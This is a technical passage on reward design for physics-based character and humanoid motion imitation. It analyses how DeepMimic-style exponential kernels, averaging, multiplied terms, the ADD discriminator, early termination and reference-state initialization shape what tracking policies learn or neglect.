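A policy that follows the right clip can still earn a high tracking reward while one arm lags or a foot lands in the wrong place. How much such an error lowers the reward depends on the weight of each term, the width of its kernel, and whether the formula sums or averages the errors.

### DeepMimic's reward in full

At each step, Peng and colleagues compute

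imitation reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.10 × velocity + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.10 × centre of mass

Each term is an exponential kernel, exp(−a × sum of squared errors), which equals 1 for a perfect match.

| Term | Errors in the sum | Weight | Scale a | Steepest at an error of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Rotation of each joint away from the clip | 0.65 | 2 | 0.50 rad (29°) |
| Velocity | Angular velocity of each joint | 0.10 | 0.1 | 2.2 rad/s |
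| Hands and feet | Position of each hand and foot | 0.15 | 40 | 0.11 m |
| Centre of mass | Position of the centre of mass | 0.10 | 10 | 0.22 m |

The weights add up to 1, so perfect tracking earns a reward of 1 per step. Peng and colleagues used the same constants for every clip, from walking to backflips. They acknowledge the weights need "some care", but they don't vary the weights or scales in their ablations.

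### Where the kernel goes flat

The last column of the table follows from the kernel's slope. For a single error e,

kernel = exp(−a e²)

slope = −2 a e × exp(−a e²)

The slope is zero at a perfect match because of the factor e, and it approaches zero for large errors because of the exponential. Differentiating again and setting the result to zero gives 1 − 2ae² = 0, so the kernel is steepest at e = 1/√(2a). *BlinkMimic* (2026), which trains humanoid trackers on a single graphics processor, calculates that the slope drops to 30 per cent of its peak at about 2.2 times this error and to 3.5 per cent at about 3.2 times. For DeepMimic's hands and feet, those errors are 25 cm and 35 cm.

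Suppose one foot is in the wrong place and the other foot and both hands are exactly right.

| Foot error | Value of the kernel | Reward lost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.67 | 0.049 |
| 0.3 m | 0.027 | 0.146 |
| 0.5 m | 0.00005 | 0.150 |

Moving the foot from 30 cm to 10 cm away from its correct position gains 0.096 per step, but moving it from 50 cm to 30 cm away gains only 0.004. A policy usually improves through smaller changes, and moving the foot from 50 cm to 40 cm away gains only about 0.0002. PPO has to detect this gain among much larger random variations in return. The correct position still earns more reward, so a badly placed foot is, on its own, a local optimum rather than an exploit.

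A large error in one foot also reduces the penalty for errors in the other limbs, because all four errors are inside the same exponential. A 10 cm hand error alone lowers the reward by 0.049 per step. If a foot is already 30 cm off, the same hand error lowers it by only 0.0013.

The pose term partly makes up for this. If the foot is half a metre off because the hip of an 85 cm leg has turned 0.6 radians too far, the pose term loses about 0.33 per step and is close to its steepest point. The flat region matters more when the joint angles are right but the whole body is in the wrong place, since DeepMimic measures hand and foot positions in world coordinates. A character with perfect pose and velocities that has drifted half a metre from the clip still earns about 0.76 per step. Moving 10 cm back toward the clip gains about 0.012, nearly all of it from the centre-of-mass term.

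One remedy is to start training close to the clip. *BlinkMimic* uses a residual policy, which outputs a correction to the clip's next joint angles and begins with corrections near zero. *BlinkMimic* attributes the benefit to starting where every kernel still has a useful slope. This argument applies especially directly to *BlinkMimic* because it trains the policy with derivatives from a learned model of the simulator, and PPO doesn't use such derivatives. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used PPO and compared residual actions with actions around a fixed posture. Without the residual, the joint-angle error at the end of training was only 5 per cent higher. A residual policy might mainly speed up early learning, which a comparison of final errors wouldn't show.

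### When giving up a term pays

A policy can exploit a tracking reward by neglecting a body part when imitating that part makes a fall more likely. Peng and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, so a policy that tracks perfectly and earns 1 per step indefinitely has a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A policy that never falls but gives up the hands-and-feet term earns at most 0.85 per step, for a return of 0.85/0.05 = 17. Neglecting the hands and feet can therefore earn more if tracking them causes enough falls to bring the expected return below 17.

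Now suppose that tracking everything adds a risk p of falling at each step, and that a fall ends all further reward. Perfect tracking is then worth

value = 1/[1 − γ(1 − p)]

This equals 17 when p is about 0.93 per cent. Above that risk, giving up the term earns more, so neglecting the hands and feet is an exploit. Below it, full tracking earns more, and a policy that neglects them is at best in a local optimum.

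A risk of 0.93 per cent per step is large. At 30 steps a second, it means a 24 per cent chance of falling within one second. For a share f of the reward, the general break-even point is

p = (1 − γ) f/[γ (1 − f)]

Recent trackers often discount future rewards less, which makes safety more valuable. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman use γ = 0.99 and 50 steps a second. With those settings, giving up 15 per cent of the reward would increase the expected return once full tracking added a risk of 0.18 per cent per step, or about 8.5 per cent per second. The break-even risk falls as f falls, so a policy may gain by neglecting a joint that contributes very little to the reward, even if this makes it only slightly safer.

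### What averaging hides

A single joint often counts for very little in recent humanoid trackers because they average the squared errors before applying the kernel. *BeyondMimic* (2025) does this with the positions, rotations and velocities of a set of body parts. *PHUMA* (2025), a dataset of humanoid motions that includes experiments with this reward, lists its scales as 0.3 m for position, 0.4 radians for rotation and 1 m/s for velocity. The position kernel is

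kernel = exp(−average squared error/σ²)

with σ = 0.3 m. If only one of B body parts is off by e, the average is e²/B. The kernel for that part is therefore √B times wider than σ suggests. With ten body parts it is steepest at an error of 0.67 m, so it rarely goes flat, but even a large error costs little.

A smaller σ can offset the averaging. *MAPO* (2026) sets σ to 0.05 m and gives body positions a weight of 20, compared with 1 for orientations and velocities. *UniExo* (2026), which trains a simulated body with muscles to walk in an exoskeleton, averages over seven body parts with a scale equivalent to a σ of about 0.07 m. The table shows how much of the position term a policy loses when one body part is out of position and the others are exact. It assumes squared errors throughout, and ten body parts for *BeyondMimic* and *MAPO*.

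| Reward | Lost at 10 cm (%) | Lost at 30 cm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMimic, sum over hands and feet | 33 | 97 |
| *BeyondMimic*, average, σ = 0.3 m | 1 | 10 |
| *MAPO*, average, σ = 0.05 m | 33 | 97 |
| *UniExo*, average, σ ≈ 0.07 m | 25 | 92 |

The narrow kernels are instead nearly flat when errors are large. If every body part is 15 cm off, as could easily happen early in training, *MAPO*'s position term is about 0.01 per cent of its maximum.

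Joint angles show the same effect. One joint that is half a radian off lowers DeepMimic's total reward by 26 per cent through the pose term. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman average the joint-angle error over 29 joints with σ = 0.3 radians, and this term supplies 1 of the 6.5 points that perfect tracking earns. The same error lowers their term by 9 per cent and the total by 1.4 per cent, plus any loss in the terms for body position and orientation. Counting the joint-angle term alone, a policy would earn more reward by leaving the joint wrong if that reduced the risk of failure by as little as 0.7 per cent per second.

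Wide kernels also tolerate movements that are too small or too late. Suppose the clip shows a hand waving 15 cm to either side once a second, and the policy gets everything else right. With *BeyondMimic*'s scales and ten body parts, the losses are:

| What the hand does | Position term lost (%) | Velocity term lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waves half as far | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Waves 0.1 seconds late | 0.5 | 1.7 |
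| Doesn't wave | 1.2 | 4.3 |

A viewer would immediately notice a missing wave, but leaving it out lowers two terms of the tracking reward by only a few per cent. These rewards also include penalties, such as one on rapid changes of action, and keeping the hand still may reduce them. If the penalties fall by more than the tracking terms do, the policy exploits the reward by keeping the hand still.

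*UniExo* also uses an average to decide when to end an episode, which happens when the mean deviation of the seven body parts from the clip exceeds 0.3 m. One hand could be a metre off without ending the episode if the other six parts were close to the clip.

### Evidence from different weights and scales

Few experiments isolate the weights or scales, but several results suggest that no fixed set suits every motion. In *ADD*, Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025) compared DeepMimic's reward with a learned way of combining the errors. They say the weights and scales take a lot of work to tune and may need adjusting for each motion. With DeepMimic's reward, the average position error was 0.013 m for running but 0.223 m for the Double Kong, a five-second clip of vaulting over obstacles. The learned combination did much better on the vault, at 0.030 m, but much worse on the run, at 0.165 m.

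The spread between training runs helps separate reward problems from search problems. For a cartwheel, five runs with DeepMimic's reward had an average error of 0.144 m and a standard deviation of 0.153 m, so at least one run must have gone far worse than the others. Since a better cartwheel presumably earned more reward, the bad runs look like local optima. For the vault, the standard deviation was only 0.006 m, so all five runs failed to a similar degree. The cause could be an exploit or a local optimum that every run reached. The position errors don't show which, and because they are averaged over the body, they don't show which joints went wrong either.

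Scales tuned on one motion may not suit another. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2024) trained a simulated character to imitate sign language and tuned the reward on a single sign. When the researchers applied the same settings to five signs, with ten runs each, only three reached a cumulative reward of around 1,800. They then returned to earlier scale settings to check whether their changes had helped.

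One of those changes reduced the scale for body velocity from 0.1 to 0.005, to raise the reward from that term. Reducing the scale widens the kernel, which raises the reward even if the motion stays the same. For example, a summed squared error of 20 earns a reward of 0.14 with the old scale and 0.90 with the new one. A higher return after such a change is therefore not evidence of better imitation.

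Some designers avoid the exponential kernel. *KinTwin* (2025), which reproduces patients' movements with simulated muscles and joints, subtracts weighted squared errors from a constant. The slope of a squared error grows with the error, so the policy always has a strong incentive to correct a badly placed limb. The constant keeps the reward generally positive, so that the policy doesn't gain by falling early. *KinTwin* cites earlier work in which squared errors gave more precise tracking. *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a quadratic penalty to an exponential kernel. It also adapts the scale to each motion, which is another way to make a tracking reward respond to neglected errors.

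### Leaving joints out on purpose

Designers sometimes want a policy to ignore part of a clip. *KinTwin* gives pelvis height no weight because the simulated floor may not line up exactly with the floor in the recording. *Traceable Human-to-Humanoid Sign Language Benchmarking* (2026) gives leg pose a weight of 0.25 and a wide kernel, while the waist and arms get a weight of 1.75 and a narrower kernel. If its kernel has the same form as *BeyondMimic*'s, an error of half a radian in every leg joint lowers the reward by 0.13 per step, while the same error in every waist and arm joint lowers it by 1.38.

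Cheng, Ji and colleagues (2024) left the legs out of the imitation reward in *Expressive Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*. Their method, ExBody, trained the 19-joint Unitree H1 humanoid on 780 motion-capture clips. The reward measured how closely nine upper-body joints and the positions of the shoulders, elbows and hands matched the clip. The legs only had to keep the robot moving at the clip's speed, with the right heading and body tilt. The robot has fewer joints than a person and limited torque, and the researchers found that copying human leg motion made the policy brittle.

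They tested this choice by training another policy to imitate the whole body. On movement commands from the clips, average episode length fell from 16.9 to 13.3, and total reward for matching the commanded velocity from 319 to 246. Reward divided by episode length was about 19 for both policies, so the full-body policy matched the velocity about equally well but failed sooner. Although it was trained to imitate the legs, it took several steps to steady itself where the clip showed one.

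How the legs move still matters when the tracking reward leaves them free. When Cheng and colleagues added an AMP style reward to ExBody, the robot walked with straighter legs, lifted its feet less and tended to stumble. Its average tilt in tests on the real robot was 0.087 radians, compared with 0.051 without the style reward.

A policy can also neglect something its designers rewarded. One comparison policy was trained on random movement commands instead of commands from the clips. It knelt down immediately and ignored the commands, although matching the commanded velocity was worth 6 of the 13 tracking points. Cheng and colleagues say it neglected movement in favor of the upper body. But its reward for upper-body positions was also only two thirds of ExBody's on random commands, and half on commands from the clips.

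Kneeling appears to have been a local optimum. On random commands, the three published tracking rewards total 949 for the kneeling policy and 1,140 for ExBody. These totals omit the penalties and the rewards for joint angles and heading. The velocity reward helps explain why the policy kept kneeling. It scales with exp(−4 × error), so a motionless robot commanded to move at 1 m/s earns 0.11 of a possible 6 points. Moving at 0.1 m/s would add only 0.05, and trying to stand up and walk would risk a fall.

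### Finding a neglected joint

The training reward is a poor way to detect neglected joints because it undercounts their errors. The published totals for ExBody contain no leg errors, so the researchers had to watch the full-body policy to see its extra steps. Designers can find neglected joints by measuring each joint's error separately, including errors that the reward omits or hides in an average.

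Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's comparison with TWIST2, another humanoid tracker, shows how much the choice of measure matters. They retrained TWIST2 on their training clips and ran it on the same test motions.

| Average error | Their controller | TWIST2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of nine body parts | 0.044 m | 0.039 m |
| Orientation of the same parts | 0.123 rad | 0.186 rad |
| Joint angles | 0.377 rad | 0.521 rad |
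| Joint velocities | 1.69 rad/s | 3.06 rad/s |

TWIST2 has smaller position errors than the other system, but these errors don't capture a forearm twisting about its own axis, which moves neither the elbow nor the wrist. The two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that TWIST2's reward caused its larger joint errors.

Even the joint-angle figures combine the errors of 29 joints into one number. If 0.377 radians is the length of the whole error vector, every joint could be off by 0.07 radians, or one joint could be off by 0.377 radians while the other 28 have no error.

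Joint errors also need to be judged against how far each joint should move. An average error of 0.1 radians is good for a hip that swings through a full radian, but a wrist that should move by 0.1 radians could have the same error and may not be moving at all. Each joint's error can be compared with the error it would have if it stayed at its average angle throughout the clip. If the policy does no better than that, it is ignoring the joint's movement. Shifting the recorded angles in time to find the best match distinguishes lag from reduced amplitude.

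Comparing only the range of motion can miss a lag. Cheng and colleagues plotted 10,000 hand positions from the clips and 10,000 from ExBody, and the two clouds look nearly identical. The match shows that the hands reached the right places, but a hand always half a second late would produce the same cloud.

A loose error tolerance also hides neglected joints. *Athena-WBC* plots success rate against the permitted error for key body parts, because controllers that look equal at a loose tolerance can differ at a strict one. It also reports a tracking error that gives more weight to the salient parts of a motion.

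To test whether a policy gains reward by neglecting a joint, designers can make that joint follow the reference clip and leave the rest of the policy unchanged. If the return rises, the neglect was not an exploit. A lower return is less conclusive, because the policy never learned to balance while that joint was moving.

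## Tracking rewards that adjust to the neglected errors

A fixed tracking reward weighs each kind of error the same way throughout training, no matter how well the policy already handles it. Several methods make the reward depend more on the errors that remain. The simplest one changes how the reward formula combines its terms, and the most elaborate replaces the formula with a discriminator.

### Multiplying the terms

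If a designer multiplies the four terms of DeepMimic's reward instead of adding them, one bad term lowers the whole reward.

| Situation | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Everything exact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One foot 30 cm out of place | 0.85 | 0.027 |
| All four terms at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| The same, with the pose term raised to 0.2 | 0.165 | 0.0002 |

Multiplying the reward terms removes the incentive to track the hands and feet poorly in order to keep balance. With DeepMimic's discount factor of 0.95, a policy that leaves the foot 30 cm off forever receives 0.027 per step, for a return of 0.027/0.05 = 0.54. This is less than the return of 1 for a policy that tracks the clip exactly for one step and then falls.

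The last two rows show the cost. Early in training every term is low, and doubling the pose term adds only 0.0001. The reason is that a product of exponential kernels is itself a single kernel:

exp(−a₁E₁) × exp(−a₂E₂) = exp(−(a₁E₁ + a₂E₂))

Here E₁ and E₂ are sums of squared errors. The weights have disappeared, and a large error in any term makes the reward nearly flat for all of them. In the weighted sum, a foot that is 50 cm off doesn't change how much a better pose increases the reward. In the product, the same error multiplies that increase by 0.00005. Scaling up the reward doesn't solve this, because the return then depends mostly on the few moments when all the terms are good at once. Multiplying the terms can therefore remove an exploit but also make a local optimum harder to leave.

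A minimum value for one factor softens the problem. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, print an example from a standard benchmark, in which a two-legged walker should run at 8 m/s:

reward = standing score × (5 × speed score + 1)/6

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A walker that stands still earns a sixth of the maximum, so getting up is rewarded even before the walker can run. One that slides along flat on the ground at full speed has a standing score of about 0.13 and earns less than one that stands still.

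### Keeping a slope at large errors

*HuMBLE* instead keeps the sum and adds a quadratic penalty to the kernel. If the penalty on DeepMimic's hands and feet were 0.5 times the squared error (an invented weight), moving a foot from 50 cm to 40 cm away from its target would raise the reward by 0.045 per step instead of 0.0002. The penalty changes little close to the target, where an error of 10 cm would lower the reward by 0.054 instead of 0.049.

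The penalty has no lower limit, so the total reward can become negative. A foot that is a metre off reduces the reward by 0.5 per step, and early in training the other terms may not offset this. The policy could then increase its total reward by falling early, as the sprinting humanoid did when its discriminator gave negative scores.

Flat kernels also help when a target is unreachable, and the quadratic term removes this benefit. If a badly retargeted clip puts a foot 30 cm below the floor, no policy can reach the target. An exponential kernel gives almost no extra reward for moving the foot slightly closer, so the policy can track the rest of the motion. With a quadratic penalty, moving the foot closer still increases the reward substantially, so the policy may bend the whole body to reduce an error that it can't eliminate.

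### Kernels that tighten during training

Since wide kernels tolerate small errors and narrow ones give no guidance on large errors, a designer can start with a wide kernel and narrow it as the policy improves. *KungfuBot* (2025), a humanoid tracker, tightens its kernel scales as the errors fall. A simple rule of this kind is

new σ = the smaller of the old σ and the recent average error

In the averaged position kernel with ten body parts and σ = 0.3 m, a hand 30 cm out of place reduces the term by only 10 per cent if the other nine parts are exact. The root-mean-square error is then 9.5 cm, and once σ has shrunk to that value, the same hand error causes a 63 per cent reduction. The rule increases the penalty for the neglected hand without any information about which part is wrong, because the hand accounts for all the remaining error.

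While σ shrinks along with the error, the term stays near exp(−1), or 0.37, however accurate the policy is, so a flat reward curve doesn't mean that the policy has stopped improving. The rule never widens the kernel. If the average error later returns to 30 cm, the term falls to 0.00005, which is too small to guide the policy.

A test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a reward's scales can matter more than its weights. They trained a humanoid on more than an hour of varied motion, using six versions of DeepMimic's reward. Four versions had the same weights but different scales. Two of these tracked well and learned quickly, one learned slowly, and one did badly on every measure. Two versions had the same scales but quite different weights, and both did well. The worst version's joint-velocity scale was a thousand times the default, so its velocity term must have been close to zero nearly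 all the time.

*HuMBLE* adapts the scale to each motion. Its data range from small steps to sprints, and an error that is minor in a sprint could be as large as the whole movement in a small step.

### A separate critic for each group of errors

PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict returns. With a single critic for the whole reward, random variation in a large term can hide an improvement in a small one. Suppose the return from the pose term typically varies by 1 between attempts, and the return from the hand term by 0.02. An action that improves the hand return by 0.02 is then very hard to detect in the total.

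Zhang and colleagues describe earlier systems that give each objective its own critic and train one policy on all of them. These systems can divide each objective's result by its usual variation before adding the results together, so the same improvement in the hands counts for as much as a typical change in the pose.

Rescaling also amplifies noise. If the policy can't improve a group any further, the group's results vary only by chance, and rescaling gives that variation as much influence as real progress in other groups. The designer also has to choose the groups, and averaging within a group can still hide one joint's error.

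### A discriminator for tracking errors

The adversarial differential discriminator (ADD) leaves the balance among errors to a network. At each step, the software subtracts the character's features from those of the matching frame in the clip. The result is a vector Δ of tracking errors, which covers:

- the position, rotation and velocity of the root
- the position of each joint relative to the root
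- the rotation and velocity of each joint

Unlike AMP's discriminator, ADD's receives only Δ, and its sole positive example is the vector of zeros, which stands for perfect tracking. All the policy's error vectors are negative examples. The discriminator's output D lies between 0 and 1, and training maximizes

log D(0) + average of log(1 − D(Δ)) − λ × average of ‖gradient of D at Δ‖²

The policy's reward is −log(1 − D(Δ)), the logarithmic form that GAIL used. The policy still follows the clip frame by frame.

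If a policy tracks the legs well but lets the arms lag, the arm errors separate its error vectors from zero. The discriminator learns a score that falls steeply as the arm errors grow, so correcting the arms earns more reward. Once the arms improve, the score depends more on other errors. The slope of the score with respect to each error thus acts as a weight that changes during training.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns the curve cos(x^2.5) from 512 points. The curve is smooth near zero and oscillates faster as x grows. The discriminator received all 512 prediction errors at once. Its weights were random at first, then shifted to the oscillating part as the network learned the smooth part. The demonstration is clean, but a body's errors are less uniform than these, which all have the same units and occupy one entry each.

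### Why the score collapses to a spike

Without the last term of the objective, the best discriminator would give a score of 1 to the zero vector and 0 to everything else. A real policy's error is never exactly zero, so these scores would perfectly separate the policy's errors from the positive example. Errors of a centimetre and a metre would then both earn zero reward. This complete saturation is more likely because the discriminator has only one positive example.

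AMP applies its gradient penalty at the recorded motion. In ADD, that would mean applying it only at the zero error vector, where it could do little more than smooth the peak in the discriminator's output. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply it to the policy's error vectors. A discriminator that peaks sharply at zero is flat almost everywhere else, so the penalty can only work if some of those vectors are close to zero. Some probably are, because episodes begin in states taken from the clip, so the error starts at zero and then grows.

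The researchers compared five arrangements of the penalty on several motions.

| Where the penalty applies | Result |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Much larger errors, often no usable policy |
| Zero vector only | Better, but less accurate and slower than the next two |
| Policy's error vectors | Among the lowest errors |
| Both | About as accurate, and slightly faster to learn |
| Points in between, with a target slope of 1 (the Wasserstein form) | Much larger errors |

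The Wasserstein form had done better than AMP's form in the multi-task humanoid experiment, so a ranking of penalties found with one kind of discriminator evidently doesn't hold for another.

### Results on single clips

Zhang and colleagues compared ADD with DeepMimic's reward on 13 clips, with five training runs for each. Unlike the 2018 formula, the DeepMimic reward in this comparison has a separate term for root velocity and, for most errors, much wider kernels. The table gives the mean position error, its standard deviation across runs, and the mean joint velocity error for nine of the clips.

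| Clip | Position, DeepMimic (m) | Position, ADD (m) | Velocity, DeepMimic (rad/s) | Velocity, ADD (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Kong vault | 0.223 ± 0.006 | 0.030 ± 0.001 | 0.784 | 0.473 |
| Cartwheel | 0.144 ± 0.153 | 0.017 ± 0.000 | 0.659 | 0.317 |
| Spinkick | 0.078 ± 0.062 | 0.025 ± 0.000 | 1.222 | 0.774 |
| Backflip | 0.111 ± 0.054 | 0.062 ± 0.001 | 1.103 | 0.878 |
| Walk | 0.009 ± 0.001 | 0.009 ± 0.001 | 0.286 | 0.213 |
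| Jog | 0.021 ± 0.000 | 0.024 ± 0.004 | 0.575 | 0.507 |
| Sideflip | 0.138 ± 0.004 | 0.145 ± 0.006 | 1.118 | 1.350 |
| Roll | 0.115 ± 0.132 | 0.152 ± 0.005 | 0.994 | 1.330 |
| Run | 0.013 ± 0.002 | 0.165 ± 0.017 | 0.584 | 0.478 |

ADD had a lower velocity error than DeepMimic on 11 of the 13 clips, which fits the smoother motion in the researchers' videos. Its results also varied less between runs on most clips. On the backflip and the cartwheel, about half of the DeepMimic runs ended in a local optimum, while ADD's runs hardly differed. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per method on the hour-long collection of varied motion, where the position errors were almost the same, at 0.029 m for DeepMimic and 0.028 m for ADD. Training on a single clip took about 9 hours with ADD and 6.5 hours with DeepMimic.

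In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues averaged the errors over 32 test episodes per policy. In the later version, they report 4,096. The figures for individual clips are the same in both versions to the last digit, so they may still come from the smaller tests.

On the vault, the DeepMimic policies tripped at the boxes and then ran in place. A character running in place loses nearly all of the root-velocity and centre-of-mass terms, which together supply 0.30 of the reward, so it earns at most about 0.70 per step. ADD's policies followed the vault to within 3 cm, so the body can perform it, and tracking that close would very probably earn more than 0.70 under DeepMimic's formula. Running in place was therefore most likely a local optimum, which couldn't be determined from the position errors alone. ADD may have succeeded here more because its reward was easier to optimize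 than because it treated neglected joints better. Any improvement in those joints can't be seen in the whole-body averages.

ADD can also get stuck in local optima. On the sideflip, the character stood on the ground and never completed the flip. On the roll, it lay down and got up again. These failures are very unlikely to be exploits of the error vector, because a correct roll would have smaller errors and so, by construction, a higher score. Zhang and colleagues say earlier trackers avoid such behaviour by ending an episode when the pose strays too far from the clip. They left this rule out to compare the rewards alone.

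### Running in the wrong place

On the running clip, ADD's position error was more than twelve times DeepMimic's and about the same as AMP's, even though AMP isn't designed to synchronise the character with the clip. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the position of the root. Their measure averages the root's error with the errors of all the joints relative to the root. If the joints were off by only a centimetre or two, as the low velocity error suggests, the root must have been roughly two metres out of place.

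They hypothesize that the root's position occupies only three entries of a long vector, and that the gradient penalty stops the discriminator from giving those entries much more weight than the rest. The geometry supports this, because when the slope of the score is limited, the score can change at most in proportion to the length of the error vector. An error of 0.1 in a single entry has a length of 0.1, while the same error in 25 entries has a length of 0.5. A wrongly turned hip causes errors in many entries because it shifts the position and rotation of everything below it, whereas a runner who lags behind the clip has an error mainly in one entry, the forward position.

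So on this clip ADD still neglected an error, but a different one. DeepMimic gives the centre of mass its own term, which guarantees it a fixed share of the reward however few numbers describe it. ADD has no such guarantee, so errors that appear in many entries can outweigh an error that appears in few.

The hypothesis is untested, and it doesn't explain why ADD's error was only 0.024 m in the jogging clip, where the root has the same three entries. Speed may matter, since a faster runner falls behind sooner. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, on a simulated Sony robot. ADD was more accurate than DeepMimic for a kick (0.008 m against 0.012) and a punch (0.005 against 0.007), but less accurate for walking (0.036 against 0.013).

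### What designers still set by hand

Multiplying the root's entries by a constant would test the hypothesis directly. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in a steering task, where the character had to imitate a clip while moving at a commanded speed in a commanded direction. They appended the steering errors to the vector and multiplied them by 50. The table shows the errors for both imitation and steering.

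| Measure | AMP | DeepMimic | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error, running (m) | 0.188 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| Velocity error, running (m/s) | 0.810 | 0.882 | 0.803 |
| Position error, walking (m) | 0.117 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| Velocity error, walking (m/s) | 0.374 | 0.411 | 0.274 |

ADD was best on every measure, and its position error for running was far below the 0.165 m in the plain imitation test. But the two position errors may not measure the same thing, because a character that turns on command can't also follow the clip's original path. The lower error therefore doesn't prove that amplification corrects the neglect of the root.

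The factor of 50 is a hand-set weight, the kind ADD is supposed to make unnecessary. The gradient penalty's strength also needed adjusting, from 1 for most humanoid clips to 0.1 for a climbing clip and 0.001 for the two-legged benchmark walker. ADD still needs much less tuning than DeepMimic, which has five weights, five scales and a weight for each joint.

ADD can also replace hand-written rewards for tasks that have no reference clip. For a Unitree Go1 robot dog, Zhang and colleagues built the vector from 12 errors, such as deviations from the commanded velocity and joint torques above a set threshold. A robot trained with a tuned reward shuffled and jittered, while the ADD robot lifted its feet higher and took longer strides. But the ADD robot followed the commanded forward and sideways velocity slightly less well. The running clip also showed a small loss on an error with few entries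 in the vector, although here no error has many entries.

These experiments compare ADD only with DeepMimic's weighted sum and AMP. It is unclear whether a simpler remedy, such as tightening kernels or using separate critics, would have done as well on the vault without losing track of the root.

### A body with 700 muscles

ADD is most attractive when there are too many errors to weight by hand. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (Wei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a simulated human body with about 700 muscles. The error vector contains the root's position and rotation, the joint angles and the positions of key body segments. The average joint-angle error was at most 2 degrees for walking. For cartwheels, spin kicks, backflips and other fast motions, it was at most 7 degrees, and body positions were off by about 6 cm.

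They also trained the body to walk and run with PPO and with a method that explores more selectively, favoring actions that a learned value function rates highly. On the running clip, the selective method brought the errors of the joints, the root and the body segments close to zero within about 100 million steps, while PPO's errors stayed much higher throughout. A policy trained with an ADD reward can therefore track the root accurately in running, at least on this body. Zhang and colleagues trained with PPO, so weak exploration may have contributed to their failure on the running clip. The bodies, clips and features differ too much between the two studies to confirm this, and the comparison of exploration methods doesn't show how well a hand-written reward would have worked.

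All of these remedies can correct only the errors they measure. A body with this many muscles can produce the same walk in many ways, and the error vector contains no muscle activity, so the discriminator can't detect when a policy uses the wrong muscles. When Wei and colleagues rewarded imitation alone, the simulated muscle activity had an average correlation of 0.48 with recordings from ten muscle groups in people. When they added agreement with those recordings as a training goal, the correlation rose to 0.97, and the visible motion was nearly identical. If the purpose is to learn which muscles people use, a policy that walks correctly with the wrong muscles exploits the reward, and preventing this requires adding muscle activity to the error vector.

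## Early termination and starting from reference states

ADD's character stayed standing on the ground instead of performing a sideflip, although completing the flip would have earned more reward. A better reward formula can't help much if the policy never gets far enough into a motion to earn the reward for it. Two common techniques change the training episodes instead. Early termination sets when an episode ends, and reference state initialization sets where it begins. Researchers had used versions of both before 2018 but had rarely measured their effects, which Peng and colleagues did in DeepMimic.

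### What each device changes

In DeepMimic, an episode ended after 20 seconds, or as soon as a body part such as the torso or head touched the ground. After a fall, the character received no reward for the rest of the 20 seconds. This lowers the return of any policy that falls, because the character cannot get partial reward for moving its limbs correctly on the floor.

Early termination also changes which states fill the training data. At 30 decisions a second, a 20-second episode has 600 steps. If the character falls after one second, 570 of those steps show it struggling on the ground. With early termination, 600 steps would instead cover 20 one-second attempts at the motion. Peng and colleagues compare the excess of fallen states to class imbalance in supervised learning, where a network trained mostly on one kind of example uses most of its capacity to fit that kind.

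Reference state initialization starts each episode at a random frame of the clip, with the character's pose and velocities set to match. The reward for a given movement stays the same, but the policy visits later parts of the clip before it can reach them unaided. A policy learns that a state is valuable only by visiting it, so if the character has never been upside down in the air, the policy has no evidence that this state leads to reward.

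The random starts also let the policy learn the parts of a motion out of order. If some episodes of a backflip begin just before the landing, the policy can learn to land first, and attempting the jump can then earn it more reward.

### The two ablations

Peng and colleagues trained policies with both early termination and starts from reference states, and with one of the two removed. The table shows the average return as a share of the maximum. They tested every policy from a fixed state and without early termination, regardless of how it was trained.

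| Motion | Without early termination | Without reference state initialization | Both devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Spinkick | 0.358 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| Sideflip | 0.355 | 0.717 | 0.823 |
| Backflip | 0.379 | 0.730 | 0.791 |

When DeepMimic's characters were trained without early termination, they fell and then mimed the motion while lying on the ground. On the three acrobatic motions, these policies earned less than half the reward of the full method in the same test, so miming counts as a local optimum. The behavior persists because most of the reward depends on joint angles, and a character on its back can still earn reward by moving its limbs in time with the clip.

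The discount factor makes this local optimum harder to leave than the table suggests. DeepMimic's shorter clip of getting up lasts 3.28 seconds, or about 98 steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward that far away counts for 0.7 per cent of the same reward now. Suppose a character on the ground earns 0.38 per step by miming and would earn 0.79 once back on its feet. Getting up would then add about 0.05 to a discounted return of 7.6. If the effort of getting up reduced the reward by more than 0.003 per step, the character would earn a higher return by staying down.

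A character that has already fallen may therefore be exploiting the discounted return by miming, even though a policy that never falls earns far more. Longer training would not remove this exploit, but early termination does, because it cuts the reward for miming to zero.

Without reference state initialization, the backflip policy learned the small backward hop described earlier, a local optimum with a return only about 8 per cent below the flip's. The gap was 13 per cent on the sideflip, while the spinkick policy scored 0.01 higher without the initialization. Peng and colleagues say that policies trained this way often failed to reproduce the intended motion, but they describe only the backflip. The spinkick policy may have exploited the reward, earning as much for a wrong motion as for the right one, or it may have learned the kick correctly, in which case the initialization made no difference.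 The scores are too close to show which happened, especially since they mostly come from single training runs.

The test conditions also affect these small gaps. A fixed starting state favors policies that always started from one in training, so the test may understate the benefit of random starts. In DeepMimic's main results, where episodes began at random frames and ended at a fall, the full method's backflip scored 0.729, nearly the same as the hop in the ablation. Comparing scores across the two tests would therefore make the flip and the hop look equally good.

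### Why AMP shuffled instead of flipping

AMP starts episodes from states drawn at random from the reference clips and, in most tasks, ends them when the character falls. The character trained on a front flip still learned the forward shuffle described earlier, which kept it from falling. Its pose error was 0.425 m, compared with 0.278 m for motion tracking. The researchers aligned the motions in time before measuring, so the error isn't simply the result of flipping at a different moment.

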